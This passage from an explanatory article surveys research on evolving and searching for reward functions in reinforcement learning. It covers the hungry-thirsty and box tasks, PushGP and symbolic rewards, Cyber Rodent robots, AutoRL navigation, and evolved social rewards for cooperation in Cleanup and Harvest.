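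Throughout the agent's lifetime, many of the 3,240 rewards led to more meals than the best reward for fitness alone, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky candidate. All of these better rewards penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties helped at all. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but rewarded this so much that the agent ate too seldom.

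An agent rewarded only for meals can also learn to drink, but more slowly. It has to drink by chance, then reach the food in time and eat. Q-learning then passes the credit back towards the water one step at a time, as in the corridor. With a thirst penalty, drinking immediately improves the reward. The agent still has to find the water, since its location changes between environments.

Rewards based only on fitness also varied greatly in how well they worked. The best one that gave zero for hunger did very poorly, while one that gave a small negative number did better. In a life without separate episodes, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it changes how the agent explores. The agent's estimates start near zero. If every hungry step brings a small loss, its estimates for the actions it has tried fall below zero, so untried actions look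 better. If hunger brings zero, nothing pushes the agent to try something new. Two rewards can therefore make the same behaviour best and still differ in how well an agent learns from them.

### Opening boxes with nothing in them

In a second experiment on the same grid, two boxes in the corners replace the food and water. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food inside escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat during the half-open step. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

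In one condition, closed boxes always held food and agents lived for 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The reward could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes. The longer 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues gives the best rewards:

| Agent and boxes | Always food: best reward | Always food: best for fitness alone | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best for fitness alone |
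|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fed, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

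When food appeared only in the second half of an agent's life, the best reward gave agents 0.04 more for being hungry with a box half open than for any other hungry state. Agents with this reward spent the first half opening empty boxes. When food appeared after step 10,000, they already knew the way to the boxes and began eating at close to their full rate. Agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

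The best rewards also made a meal more valuable when the other box was still open. This encouraged agents to run between the boxes and eat from both, while agents rewarded only for fitness mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running would be better. A box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip takes fewer.

Singh and colleagues compare the box-opening to intrinsic motivation, psychologists' term for doing something for its own sake. Harry Harlow described it in 1950 in rhesus monkeys, which worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Children explore very soon after birth, and exploration keeps its appeal even when food stops following it, which counts against the theory that animals explore because exploring has led to food before. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made the motive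 innate, and that it differs from hunger only in degree, because exploring contributes to reproduction less directly than eating does.

The resemblance to curiosity is limited, however. The evolved reward favored one event, a box opening, and the search could find it only because the experimenters had included the state of the boxes among the reward's inputs. When every closed box held food, this reward simply reinforced the step before eating.

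### A forager with a faulty model

The 2010 paper adds a task in which the reward could encourage exploration in general. The world has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches its cell. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

This agent learns a model of its world and plans with it at every step. The model assumes that what the agent senses now is all that matters for what happens next. This is false, because where the agent has already looked affects where the worm can be. The reward has two parts:

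$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second part is zero for an immediate repetition and approaches $\beta_c$ for something the agent hasn't done for a long time. Singh and colleagues searched over the two weights and averaged the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

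| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fitness alone | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating typically ate one worm and then got stuck. Its model had recorded that entering one cell led to a worm. Each failure to find another worm there lowered the estimated chance of finding one but never brought it to zero, and the agent knew of no other way to get food. It therefore kept returning to the only place where the next worm couldn't be, and did much worse than an agent that moved at random.

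The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which kept the agent searching the corridors without correcting the false beliefs in its model. An agent that remembered where it had looked and took the shortest routes could eat about 1,150 worms, so the best reward recovered roughly a third of what was possible. Giving this agent a memory might have helped more than changing its reward.

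### How can anything beat the score that defines success?

A searched-for reward can teach better than the task's own score, even though the score defines doing well, because the score has two separate uses. As fitness, it measures a whole lifetime, including the mistakes the agent makes while learning. If it were also used as the reward, it would give the agent information to learn from after each step. Changing the reward doesn't change the fitness measure. The worm-eater with the novelty reward scored higher on the same count of worms.

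If a learner could find the best policy at once, rewarding fitness would be enough. Singh and colleagues accept that rewarding fitness would also work eventually for an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world, and a learning method guaranteed to reach the best policy. Even then, another reward could raise lifetime fitness by shortening the early period of poor behaviour. Searched rewards help because learners are slow or mistaken, so the best reward for one learner may be unnecessary or harmful for a better one.

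This also explains why some shaping rewards are not enough. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Its influence fades as the agent learns, and in the boxes task it could fade before the food arrived. It also couldn't help the worm-eater, because the best plan according to that agent's model was to keep returning to the wrong place. The agent needed a reward that permanently changed its aim to get moving again.

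If a set of rewards includes fitness itself, the best reward in the set does at least as well as fitness, provided they are compared by their true averages in the environments used for the search. A search that compares noisy results tends to favour lucky candidates. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an evolutionary method and a random search each looked for good values of 12 reward parameters. When tested again, all the finalists from the evolutionary method scored lower, while those from the random search scored higher. Changing the environment can do more damage. When agents got a free action that reset their needs, they learned worse with the reward chosen by the evolutionary method than with the task's reward alone.

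### Evolving the reward as a program

The exhaustive search was possible because the Hungry-Thirsty reward had only four entries. A reward that also depended on the agent's position would need 144 entries, one for each combination of cell, hunger and thirst. Even with only two possible values per entry, there would be 2¹⁴⁴ candidates, more than 10⁴³.

Niekum (2010) replaced the list with a program in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. He used PushGP, which evolves programs in the Push language. A Push program is a sequence of numbers, variables and instructions. The computer reads it from left to right and puts each number on a stack. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back. Push normally keeps a separate stack for each type of data, but the reward programs used only decimal numbers.

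As a hand-written illustration, let `hunger` and `thirst` be 1 when the agent has that need and 0 when it doesn't. The program

`0.5 hunger 0.51 × − thirst 0.04 × −`

then reproduces the best reward from the exhaustive search, except in the rare case of an agent that is thirsty just after a meal. For a hungry and thirsty agent it runs as follows, with the top of the stack on the right:

| Read | Stack afterwards |
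|---|---|
| `0.5 hunger 0.51` | 0.5, 1, 0.51 |
| `×` | 0.5, 0.51 |
| `−` | −0.01 |
| `thirst 0.04` | −0.01, 1, 0.04 |
| `×` | −0.01, 0.04 |
| `−` | −0.05 |

Push suits evolution because almost any rearrangement of a program still runs. If an instruction lacks an input, the computer skips it. Mutation can therefore replace any part of a program, and crossover can exchange parts between two programs, without producing errors. These changes can still affect behaviour drastically. If a mutation deletes the second `×` from the program above, the last number on the stack is 0.96 for a thirsty agent and −0.04 for one that isn't, so the agent gets a large reward for being thirsty.

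Niekum tested the method on the Hungry-Thirsty task. With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward led to higher fitness than both the fitness-based reward and the best reward found by exhaustive search. It did better than the exhaustive search because evolution could tune the reward more finely, using any number instead of choosing from a fixed list.

When the program could also use the agent's two position coordinates, the search lagged until about the tenth generation and then did slightly better. The coordinates don't reveal which corner has the food, but a program could use them to favour corners in general. Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. These slowed progress relatively little, so selection could find the relevant variables among irrelevant ones. That is encouraging for larger problems, but all these tests used a 36-cell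 grid.

Niekum suggested that evolved rewards might one day help agents divide large tasks into reusable skills. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) states that the approach already allows this, but Niekum's experiment did not test it.

### Where the search is most useful

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) identify three kinds of problem that suit a searched-for reward: those with a range of environments, those with environments that change during the agent's life, and those with short lifetimes.

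Evolving the reward has an advantage over evolving behaviour directly when environments vary, as in the corridor with food at either end. In the Hungry-Thirsty task, a fixed route fails in most environments, while a reward that penalises thirst is useful in all of them.

If the environment changes during an agent's life, the agent has to learn more than once. A good reward helps each time because it still applies after the agent has learned its first solution. The agents that opened empty boxes benefited from this because their reward kept them practising until the food appeared.

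Learning speed matters more when lifetimes are short, as in the corridor, where the progress reward helped short-lived agents most. William Langdon's catalogue notes on the paper by Niekum and colleagues similarly describe a gain that was statistically significant but seemed slight in an unchanging world, and was larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents. A project with one stable task and plenty of training time therefore has less reason to do thousands of extra training runs.

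### Readable rewards for simulated robots and games

Symbolic regression searches for a formula, usually by genetic programming. Bai and colleagues describe it as a way to produce learned controllers that people can understand. Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) applied it to rewards in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LISR, represents each reward as a tree of at most three layers, built from simple operations such as addition, cosine, maximum and a test for equality. Mutation replaces one branch with a random one, and crossover swaps branches between two trees.

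In the robot experiments, LISR trained 50 agents together. Half were neural networks that changed only by mutation and crossover. Each of the other 25 had a reward tree and learned from it by gradient descent, using experience collected by all 50 agents. Fitness was the task's total score for an episode. The learners got feedback at each step only from their trees, never from the task's own reward.

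Sheikh and colleagues tested LISR on four simulated robots, with five runs of 150 million frames each. It did substantially better than evolving networks alone on three of them, though agents that learned from evolved rewards without the other half of the population performed poorly on all four. But in two games, Catcher and PixelCopter, where a helicopter has to avoid obstacles, learners with evolved rewards reached the maximum performance on their own. The full method did at least as well as all its rivals in these two games, in LunarLander and in the Atari game Amidar.

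These results don't establish that the evolved rewards taught better than the tasks' own rewards. In the robot and game experiments, the only rival that used the task's step-by-step reward also received a curiosity bonus, which may have distracted it. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that LISR needs more experience than the standard method for the robot tasks. They made a more direct comparison in simulated football with IMPALA, an established system that received a reward for moving the ball towards the goal. Both LISR and IMPALA learned to score in an empty goal, but IMPALA did better when three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper.

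One evolved reward, from the end of training on PixelCopter, is available as code. Let $a$ be the action, normally numbered 1 for climbing and 0 for doing nothing. Let $h$ be the helicopter's position, $x$ its distance from the next obstacle and $k$ its distance from the ceiling. The program works like this:

1. Take the smaller of two numbers: $p = \min(\tan(\cos x), \cos k)$.
2. Compute $u = -|a - p|$, which can never be positive.
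3. Let $m$ be the largest of several quantities, including the distance to the floor, some products of positions, and the number 1. It is therefore at least 1.
4. Set $v$ to $m/10$ if $h$ is negative, and to $a^2$ otherwise.
5. Set $z$ to 1 if $u$ and $v$ are equal, and to 0 if they aren't.
6. Give the reward $r = \min(a/10,\, z)$.

If the agent climbs, $v$ is positive and $u$ isn't, so they can't be equal. That makes $z$ zero, and the reward is the smaller of 0.1 and 0, which is 0. If the agent does nothing, the last step takes the smaller of 0 and a number that is either 0 or 1, so the reward is again 0. The program therefore always gives a reward of zero. If the experiment had used a negative number for one of the actions, that action would get a fixed penalty wherever the helicopter was.

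Sheikh and colleagues write that this reward appears to rely on trigonometric functions of position. They claim that its 22 operations are easier to analyse than the 5,634 parameters of the curiosity networks they compared it with, but not that it is interpretable. The reward is simple enough to analyse that we can see a new agent could learn nothing useful from it.

A reward like this can survive selection if fitness reflects skill that the agent already has. The published algorithm does not reset a learner's network when its tree changes, so an agent could learn to fly under one reward and keep its high score for a while under a useless one. This is the drawback of inherited skill in Lamarckian search. Finding out what a finished reward can teach would require training new agents on it alone, and Sheikh and colleagues report no such test.

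## How have evolved rewards been used to train robots?

In robot experiments, Sheikh and colleagues replaced the task's own reward with an evolved one. Other researchers have kept more of the human design. Some keep the task's reward and use evolution to add a shaping reward. Others write the terms of the reward themselves and use a search to set their weights.

### Why robots need extra rewards

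A robot's performance on a task is often easy to score, but learning from that score alone is hard. A standard simulated humanoid has 376 numbers describing its state and 17 motor commands to set at every step, and its score could be the distance it travels. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why using such a score directly as the reward works badly. The robot may take far too long to make any progress by chance, like the corridor agent rewarded only for meals. It may also make progress in an unwanted way, such as rolling along the ground. Engineers therefore add reward terms for goals such as saving energy and keeping the torso upright, train the robot, watch what it does, adjust the terms' weights and train it again.

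Rewards added to guide learning can backfire. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a target in 1998. They rewarded every move towards the target but didn't penalise moves away from it, so the bicycle at first learned to ride in tiny circles near its starting point.

A remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the learner receives an extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

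$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor, as in the Q-learning rule. Over $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted extra reward adds up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero at the target, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for a ride that ends there. A ride that never ends has the same total, because $\gamma^T$ approaches zero. The extra reward therefore can't change which policy is best.

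Suppose the bicycle circles through points 10, 9, 10 and 11 metres from the target, one step apart, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. One version of the bonus gives 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the target and no penalty for moving away. The other uses the formula, with the potential equal to minus the distance to the target.

| | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
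| From 10 m to 9 m | 1 | 1.09 |
| From 9 m to 10 m | 0 | −0.90 |
| From 10 m to 11 m | 0 | −0.89 |
| From 11 m to 10 m | 1 | 1.10 |
| Circling forever, discounted total | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Riding straight to the target, discounted total | 9.6 | 10.0 |

If arriving is worth 10 and ends the ride, it adds 9.1 to the last row after discounting. When the bonus is given only for progress, circling is still worth more than twice as much as arriving. With the potential-based bonus, the two routes earn the same bonus and differ only in the reward for arriving.

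Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards without this form.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it, and the formula doesn't specify which potential to use. Ideally, each state's potential would equal the reward an agent could expect from there under the best policy, so the agent could tell whether a move was good right after making it. But working out those values amounts to solving the task, so Elfwing used evolution to search for a useful approximation.

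Elfwing also cites a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that, for most common learners, a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting with value estimates equal to the potential. An evolved potential is therefore more like an inborn expectation than a lasting goal. Ackley and Littman's creatures were also rewarded by the change in an inherited evaluation, but they had no other reward, so their evaluation networks had to supply the goal.

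### Robots that forage and mate

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, evolved shaping rewards for the Cyber Rodent, a rat-like robot 22 centimetres long. It has two wheels, a camera, a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs, and an infrared port for sending its genome to another robot. It survives by catching batteries and reproduces by exchanging genomes.

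The project had only four of these robots, too few for a population, so each robot, real or simulated, hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. To leave offspring, an agent had to mate with an agent in another robot, and its chance of success rose with its energy level. Fitness was therefore endogenous, as in Ackley and Littman's world.

Lecture slides by Doya (2017), *Neural Circuit for Mental Simulation*, show a genome with three parts: the weights of a small network that chooses between foraging and mating, the shaping rewards, and learning settings such as the learning rate. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (2014), a follow-up study by Elfwing and Doya, used 51 genes: 5 for the choice of behaviour, 42 for the shaping rewards and 4 for the learning settings.

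In that later study, the task reward was 1 for catching a battery and 1 for a successful mating. Agents learned both behaviours from scratch in lives of 1,200 steps, which lasted less than five minutes. After mating, a robot couldn't try to mate again until it had caught a battery or waited for a set time, which kept pairs from collecting the reward over and over.

The evolved shaping rewards depended on how the robot's view changed. The robot's state was the distance and angle of the nearest battery while foraging, or of the nearest robot's face while mating. A move or turn earned a bonus if it put the battery or face in a position with a higher potential. The experimenters allowed potentials to depend only on these distances and angles, and evolution determined which positions had high potentials.

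The learning settings evolved along with the rewards. According to Elfwing, the setting for random exploration quickly fell to zero for both behaviours, so the robots always took the action with the highest estimated value. Without shaping, such a robot would have little to guide it to its first battery. Another setting controls how far back along its recent moves a learner spreads credit for a reward. Across 20 simulated runs, this setting was lower in runs where agents mated more often. Elfwing takes this as a sign that good shaping rewards reduce the need to pass credit back, although a correlation between runs can't establish the cause.

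Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, also tested the method on the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They report that the best evolved combination improved early performance more than tenfold and reached reliable policies more than 60 times as fast. These gains combine the effects of the shaping reward and the learning settings, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

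Elfwing's early work shows how misleading hand-set values can be. He first concluded that robots could learn to mate only if each action lasted several steps. He later called that conclusion premature, because he found that single-step actions worked well enough with a different learning algorithm and a finer division of the robot's view.

### What carried over to real robots

Evolution on real robots would have taken too long. In the 2014 study, each robot hosted 20 agents that lived for 288 seconds each, so one generation took 96 minutes of robot time. A single run of 1,000 generations would occupy four robots continuously for more than two months, and the study had 70 runs.

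Elfwing and colleagues evolved the genomes in simulation and transferred the best ones to two real robots, which then learned to forage and mate. Elfwing reports that they learned about as well as simulated robots under the same conditions. The 2008 foraging experiment also found no significant difference between simulation and hardware. Because the robots inherited rewards and settings rather than finished policies, they could adapt to motors and cameras that differed from the simulated ones. But these tests involved few robots and simple behaviours, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there was none.

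In the simulated colonies of 2014, populations that needed less time per mating had more offspring, with a correlation of −0.84 in Doya's slides. A mating time one step shorter, about a quarter of a second, went with about one more offspring per agent. Elfwing and Doya attribute much of the difference in mating speed to the shaping rewards. But the comparison mixes worlds with between 4 and 16 batteries, and more batteries meant more energy and hence more offspring, so the effect of faster mating alone is less certain.

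Even late in evolution, a few agents never caught a battery or mated, usually because they got stuck in a corner and didn't learn to leave it. A potential based on the view of a battery or a face probably does little to guide a robot that sees neither.

The colonies also evolved two mating strategies. When a robot saw both a battery and the back of another robot, "foragers" went for the battery, while "trackers" with enough energy waited for the other robot to turn around. In one population that Elfwing and Doya tested closely, a mix with about a quarter foragers was stable. Foragers did best when they were rare, because the trackers arranged the encounters. A population of foragers alone averaged about 16 offspring per agent, compared with about 20 for trackers alone. This split appeared in the genes that control the choice between behaviours, so it is not evidence that evolution produced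 two different rewards.

### A reward for finding the way

A group at Google searched for rewards on a much larger scale, using a method they called AutoRL. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, used it to train a wheeled robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. The two tasks were to reach a nearby point and to follow a path marked by waypoints.

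The reward is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_i \theta_i r_i$. People chose the terms $r_i$, and the search chose the weights $\theta_i$. Candidates were selected by a fixed objective, which was whether the robot reached its goal or, for path following, the share of waypoints it reached. The search for each task went as follows:

1. Train 100 simulated robots in parallel, each with randomly chosen weights, for 5 million steps. This takes about 12 hours.
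2. Measure how well each trained robot meets the fixed objective.
3. Use these results to choose weights for new robots. The method, CMA-ES, draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud and gradually moves and reshapes the cloud to cover the better ones.
4. After 1,000 robots, keep the weights that led to the best result.
5. Hold this reward fixed and run a similar search over the sizes of the neural networks' layers, now selecting the robots that collect the most reward.

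The robot acts five times a second, so 5 million steps are nearly 12 days of driving for one agent and about 32 years for 1,000 agents. Chiang and colleagues say that training 1,000 agents took 12 days and that the method is not sample-efficient.

The last step turns the reward found by the search into the measure of fitness. Any flaw in that reward then affects the choice of network as well. The weights for the two tasks were:

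| Term | Reaching a point | Following a path |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint, per step | −0.333 | −0.910 |
| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Each metre of clear space to the nearest obstacle | +0.671 | not used |
| Being within 0.53 m of an obstacle | not used | −4.769 |
| Turning, per radian per second | −0.153 | not used |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 | not used |

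The penalty for a collision is smaller than the penalty for a single step in the point-reaching task, but it is 34 units in path following, so these weights don't measure how bad a collision is. The collision penalty may matter less in point reaching because the robot also earns a continual reward for keeping its distance from obstacles.

The point-reaching reward is also not potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A robot that waits one metre from its goal, just outside the area that counted as the goal in training, with two metres of clear space around it, collects about 0.56 units per step. In six seconds it earns as much as it would for reaching the goal. If arriving ends the episode, a learner that looked far enough ahead would earn more by waiting. The search kept these weights because robots trained with them usually reached the goal, but a different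 learner might not.

Chiang and colleagues then tested the trained robots in three simulated buildings, 7 to 30 times as large as the training area. In path following, the AutoRL robot succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a robot with hand-tuned rewards and networks. In reaching a point, the figures were 89% and 86.5%. With 100 tests per building, a gap of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance, but a gap of more than 10 could not. (The gains of 23% and 26% in the paper's abstract are over navigation methods that don't use reinforcement learning.)

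The hand-tuned robots tended to twirl, alternating between forward and backward motion. This lengthened their paths and was risky, because the scanner didn't cover the area behind them. The AutoRL robots drove smoothly forward. This improvement can't be credited to the reward weights alone, because the search also tuned the networks and, for path following, the spacing of the waypoints and how close the robot had to come to each one. Chiang and colleagues found that robots learned to follow paths well only once the search included these waypoint settings.

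On a real robot, the path-following and point-reaching policies completed three runs totalling about 240 metres without a collision. The only failures Chiang and colleagues saw came from obstacles below the scanner's view, such as people's feet. Unlike the Cyber Rodents, this robot ran finished policies without further learning, so the reward was used only in simulation.

### Is it better to tune the reward or the learner?

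Faust and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by leaving the networks unchanged. They used four simulated setups: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to travel, and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each standard reward has three or four terms, which favor speed or height and staying alive, and penalize effort and, in most tasks, impacts. The search changed only the weights of these terms.

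They compared this with the standard weights and with a search over the learner's settings, such as its learning rate, that kept the standard reward. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. They ran everything with two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation, and scored each trained agent over 50 attempts. They describe the search as evolutionary, but it uses a statistical model of the completed runs to predict which weights are worth trying next, rather than mutation or crossover.

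When distance or height was the fixed objective, tuning the reward always beat the standard set-up. With soft actor-critic, it also beat tuning the learner's settings on all four tasks. The gains were small on the simpler tasks but reached 489% on the travelling humanoid, which went nearly six times as far. With proximal policy optimisation, tuning the reward beat tuning the learner's settings on only two of the four tasks, the walker and the travelling humanoid.

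Part of this advantage may come from the reward having fewer values to tune. It had at most four, while the learners had 7 or 11 settings, and both searches had the same budget. A thousand trials cover four dimensions far more thoroughly than eleven. The result supports tuning the reward first when computing time is limited, but it doesn't prove that the reward matters more. Evolving the reward and the learner's settings together, as Elfwing and colleagues did, might have worked even better, but Faust and colleagues didn't test this.

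The weights also depended on the learning algorithm. For the standing task, with height as the objective, the search gave the reward for staying alive a weight of 0.97 with soft actor-critic and 0.02 with proximal policy optimisation. Each figure comes from a single winning agent, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Choosing what to select for

Searching over rewards reduces the need for hand-tuning, but someone still has to choose the objective. For the standing task, Faust and colleagues also tried using the total standard reward as the objective. The resulting humanoid was the only one that stood up fully, but it kept falling over and standing up again. With height as the objective, the humanoid rose steadily to a crouch and stayed there.

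An objective can also be too demanding for the search to use. Few humanoids reached the standing height of 1.4 metres, so a score that counted only standing would have treated sitting up, kneeling and lying on the floor as equal failures. The search would then have had the same problem as a robot that receives reward only at the end of its task. Scoring height instead let the search distinguish partial successes. Chiang and colleagues could use a yes-or-no objective because some of their goals were close and easy to reach.

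AutoRL could adjust the weights of reward terms that people had written, but it couldn't invent new terms. Later systems, including EvoNav, use language models to propose reward functions. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) does this too, and it starts each round from the best pair of reward and policy in the previous round, as in Lamarckian search, whereas AutoRL trained every agent from scratch.

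## Can evolution find rewards that make groups cooperate?

A reward that helps one agent can hurt everyone when agents affect each other's scores. Suppose two agents share an orchard that grows only if someone cleans a polluted river. Each cleaning gives each agent 2 apples, but the cleaner misses 3 apples it could have picked during that time. The table gives the first agent's score, then the second's.

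| | Second agent cleans | Second agent picks |
|---|---:|---:|
| First agent cleans | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First agent picks | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent scores 1 more by picking than by cleaning, whatever the other agent does. Two agents that each learn to raise their own score will therefore both stop cleaning and get 0, although they could have had 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) notes that agents learning from their own rewards can end up with such poor results for the group.

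A different reward can solve the problem. Cleaning lowers an agent's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so if its reward is its own score plus $w$ times the other's, it learns to clean when $w$ is above 1/2. But selection on individual scores works against such a reward. If agents pair up at random and a fraction $p$ of them clean, cleaners average $2p-1$ and pickers average $2p$. Pickers always score 1 more, so they spread until nobody cleans.

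Cleaners outscore non-cleaners when agents meet their own kind with probability $r$ above 1/2 and a random partner otherwise. Another way to favor cleaning is to give both agents the same $w$ and select it by their combined score, which is 2 when both clean and 0 when neither does.

Relatedness can also set the weight $w$. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), agents weight each other's rewards by how similar their genomes are. Two agents that share three of four genes would have a $w$ of 3/4, enough to make cleaning worthwhile. But the researchers wrote this rule, so the reward did not evolve.

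### A reward network for the whole group

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried both assortative matching and shared rewards in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks every apple destroys its supply. Players can also tag each other, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

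Each agent's reward is its own points plus a social reward $u$ from a small neural network:

$$u_i = v^\top \sigma(W^\top f_i + b)$$

The list $f_i$ describes how well each of the five players has done recently, starting with agent $i$ itself, and $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero. The network has two hidden units, so evolution sets 14 numbers, ten in $W$ and two each in $b$ and $v$. A player's recent success is a running total that shrinks by 2.5% per step, so an apple loses half its influence in about 27 steps. Another version of the network uses the reward each player expects in the near future.

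Wang and colleagues evolved these networks in two ways. In the individual version, each of 50 agents has its own reward network, and selection acts on the agent's policy and reward network together, based on the points the agent scores. In the shared version, the reward networks form a separate population. In each game, five players, each with its own policy, share one reward network. Selection is based on the player's own points for policies and on the group's total for reward networks.

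They also compared random matching with assortative matching, which puts agents of similar cooperativeness in the same game. In Cleanup, an agent counted as cooperative if it had spent many steps cleaning, and in Harvest if it had scored less than the average player. The table shows the results for networks that used recent success:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
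| None | Random | About 0 points | About 400 points |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | High | High |
| Shared | Random | High | High |

In Harvest, a group gets 400 points if everyone picks as fast as possible. The shared networks did about as well as a hand-designed reward that penalises unequal scores. Assortative matching did not help agents without a social reward, probably because they learned to stop cleaning no matter who they played with. Networks that used expected rewards did worse and were less stable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agents' poor predictions early in training.

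Evolution produced different rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights in $v$ ended up near zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large but had opposite signs. Such a network can reward apple-picking up to some rate and penalise it beyond that, which fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that agents in Harvest also had to prevent overpicking.

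### Why separate the reward from the policy?

When all the players in a game use the same reward function, agents with a selfish reward can't exploit agents with a generous one. Keeping reward networks and policies in separate populations also pairs each reward network with many policies. This makes it harder for a bad reward to survive just because it was paired with one good policy, which was a danger in Sheikh and colleagues' experiments with evolved reward programs.

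Selection still favours policies that score well individually, including those that leave the cleaning to others. But copies of these policies keep training under the shared reward and can learn to clean again. Cooperation therefore seems to depend on learning that continually corrects the free-riding that selection favours.

The shared version differs from the individual one in three ways: the players have the same reward, the reward has its own population, and selection uses the group's total. Wang and colleagues did not vary these separately, so the experiment doesn't show which was essential. In the two-agent orchard, sharing alone would be enough, because both agents score 1 if the common $w$ is above 1/2 and 0 if it isn't. Selecting individual rewards by the pair's total would also work, since a cleaner always raises that total by 1. With five players and long games, it might be harder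 to tell whose reward had helped the group.

### Does group selection build the answer in?

If experimenters select rewards by the group's score, we should expect the surviving rewards to raise that score. Gallego (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, where a language model writes one program to control all ten players in Cleanup. Cooperation there solves a joint planning problem, and it doesn't show that self-interested agents would come to cooperate.

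Wang and colleagues' agents are more independent, because they have separate policies and compete on their own scores. But none of them can reject the shared reward, so the experiment doesn't show how a generous reward could spread if each agent passed on its own reward through its own success. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups following it do well. In a real society, something would have to stop individuals from abandoning the norm when following it puts them at a disadvantage. The liking for company that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's prey doesn't show what would stop them, because staying close to others seemed to protect each individual.

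A designer can know what a group should achieve and still not know which reward will train the agents to do it. One obvious choice is to reward every agent for the group's total, but Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) warn in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* that this can produce "lazy agents". An agent that receives the same reward for its teammates' work as for its own may learn to do very little.

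How a reward function divides credit among agents can matter as much as the total reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) trained two simulated chefs separated by a counter, so that one had to pass ingredients to the other. When the chefs split the extra rewards for steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot, their average score was 65.6. The average fell to 0.4 when each reward went only to the chef who performed the step, although the rewards added up to the same amount. A search that selects reward functions by the team's score therefore still has to find a good way to divide the credit.

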